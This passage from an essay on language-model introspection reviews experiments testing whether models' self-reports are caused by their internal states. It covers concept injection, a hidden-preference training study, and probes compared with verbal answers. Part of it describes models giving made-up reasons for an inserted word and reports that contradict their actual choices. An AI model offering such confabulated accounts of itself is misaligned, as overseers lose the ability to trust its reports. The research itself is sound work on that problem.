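Experiments may not be able to settle the question completely, because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. Carruthers raised much the same problem about the monkeys that declined memory tests. Researchers have an advantage with language models because they can inspect and alter every step between the state and the report.

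### When a weaker notion is enough

For many purposes it may not matter whether the model has a second-order representation. A smoke alarm is useful even though it doesn't represent a fire as a fire. Comșa and Shanahan's definition and most of Lindsey's criteria concern what a report does and depends on. Singh and colleagues accept that such functional notions are easier to satisfy, but they object to concluding that a model that satisfies them has a dedicated ability to inspect its own states.

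A functional version would serve the user of a calendar agent well. If the agent warns that it may have lost part of the conversation, the user needs that warning to appear only when text is missing, and to appear whenever it is. The injection results are weak by that standard, because a warning that misses four cases in five isn't much use, even if it never appears by mistake.

The stronger notion matters most when conditions change. A threshold rule would miss a small but harmful change to the activations and report a large harmless one, while a state that represented "my processing has been altered" should do better in both cases. Much of the dispute is therefore about how accurate reports remain in situations unlike the test, which researchers can measure without first agreeing on a theory of representation.

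### Comparing choices with reports

Injected concepts are artificial, and no user needs a model to report them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) studies something closer to ordinary self-description. It builds on Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with randomly weighted preferences, which did not show whether the reports came from whatever drove the choices or from a separately stored description.

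Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model from 2025, to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One character might choose washing machines by noise, price and three other attributes, each with a random weight. The training examples contained only choices. The researchers then compared the weights implied by the model's choices with the weights it reported in a separate conversation.

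The model learned to choose well long before it learned to report accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose equally well but not to report accurately, and the reports of the 4B and 8B versions ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

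The difference seems to depend on where the model stores the preferences, which were five or six layers earlier in the accurate reporter than in the inaccurate one. Atkinson and colleagues then repeated the training of a 14B model that had not learned to report well, this time changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate. A plausible explanation is that the model's existing mechanisms for putting information into words can use a preference only if it is stored early enough in the network.

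They next tried to recognise accurate reporters without checking the reports. For each of 32 new characters, they trained two small add-ons, one on top of the 1,000-step model and one on top of the 3,000-step model. Both add-ons chose well, but only the one on the 3,000-step model reported accurately. They estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to the choices and, separately, to the reports. The cosine similarity between these two lists measures how far the same parts contribute to both. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, a difference of 0.26 with an interval from 0.16 to 0.36.

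An intervention by Atkinson and colleagues supported this. They switched on only the parts of the add-on that mattered most for one task, then tested the model on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the add-on's effect. Their reports and choices therefore seem to share a cause, as the causal condition requires, which would not be the case if the reports came from a separately stored description.

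The measure can't yet certify an individual model. The two groups' scores overlap, and if both are normally distributed, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would score higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one a little over 80% of the time. All the accurate reporters were also built on the later model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier model, so some of the difference could come from the extra training rather than from accuracy.

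When a model chooses a hotel on behalf of a character such as Prometheus and then reports how heavily it weighted noise level, both the choice and the report could depend on a stored belief that Prometheus hates noise. The model would then be using a first-order belief about a character twice, without representing anything about its own decision. Shared computation is therefore good evidence that the report has the right cause, but it doesn't show whether the model has a second-order representation of its decision.

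### What a model encodes and what it reports

To report a state accurately, a model must have information about it in its activations and use that information. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) measured these two conditions separately with a version of Hahami and colleagues' test. They altered OLMo 3 32B's activations for one of nine sentences. They then used a probe on the model's later activations to predict which sentence it was, and had the model answer the same question in words. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

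| Version of the model | Layer altered | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training (8.4 billion tokens) | First | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | First | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | Seventh | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training the information was almost perfectly readable, but the model's answers were no better than chance. A bad report therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the information. The last row also shows that the same model can score well or poorly at reporting, depending on where the researchers make the change.

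In an untrained network with random weights, a probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the probe's training labels. The added vector was four times as long as a typical activation vector, and the network's design alone carries traces of such a large change forward. A model that learns to report the location has learned to use a very obvious signal, so its success is little evidence of whether it could report something subtler, such as why it rejected a record.

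A successful probe also doesn't show that the model's answer depends on the information the probe detects. Rubin and colleagues mention a study by Tang and colleagues in which accurate reports of internal signals relied on other information correlated with those signals. Training on cases where the researchers had intervened reduced this reliance, presumably because interventions break the correlation.

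### Testing claims about memories and standards

These methods could test an agent's claims about its memory, and the right test depends on where the memory is stored. If it is in an external store, an engineer can cancel a hike in the database and see whether the agent's statement about its records changes, without examining the model's internals. Mullick and Tüzün's matched stores already worked this way. The store affects the statement through a summary in the model's input, much as the temperature acted through the sentence about elephants.

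Lindsey tested whether a model's claim about its own earlier words in a conversation depends on its state before it wrote them. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's response, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey added the vector for "bread" to the activations for the text before that response, Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intended more often. Adding the vector after the response had no similar effect, so the claim seems to depend partly on what the model had been about to write.

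In these cases the model's output also included a made-up reason why "bread" had come to mind, so a claim can have the right kind of cause even when the explanation given for it is false. The most effective layer differed from the one in the main injection test, which suggests that a model can have one of these abilities without the other.

It is harder to test what causes a model's reports about memories stored in its weights. Lindsey cites earlier work on a Claude model in which the mechanism for judging whether the model knows a person or thing appeared to work separately from the one that retrieves facts about it. If so, a familiar name might cause the model to say "I know who that abbot was" even when it can't retrieve anything about him. A researcher could test this by blocking fact retrieval while leaving the response to the name intact. If the model still claimed to know the abbot,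 the claim would reflect familiarity with the name. If the claim changed, it would depend on retrieval, as a user would assume.

The hidden-preference experiment comes closest to testing learned standards. Researchers could adapt it by training a model to accept or reject meeting notes instead of washing machines, using random weights on a named decision-maker, a recent date and a second source. Suppose the model learned to ignore missing decision-makers. A researcher would then ask it whether its check would catch a note without one, and look for the parts of the network that make it accept such notes. Switching those parts off should change the verdict. If the model's description of its check also changed, that would be much better evidence that the check causes the description than an accurate description alone.

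Such an experiment would need a comparison group of models that also learned a written description of the standard. Their reports could be just as accurate but might come from the description. These models should score low on Atkinson and colleagues' measure. If they didn't, the measure would be of little use for telling recall from a report caused by the standard itself. The experiment also requires access to the weights, so a customer who uses a commercial model over the internet couldn't run it. For a check written as code, the customer can run a much simpler test by editing the rule and seeing whether the agent's account of it changes.
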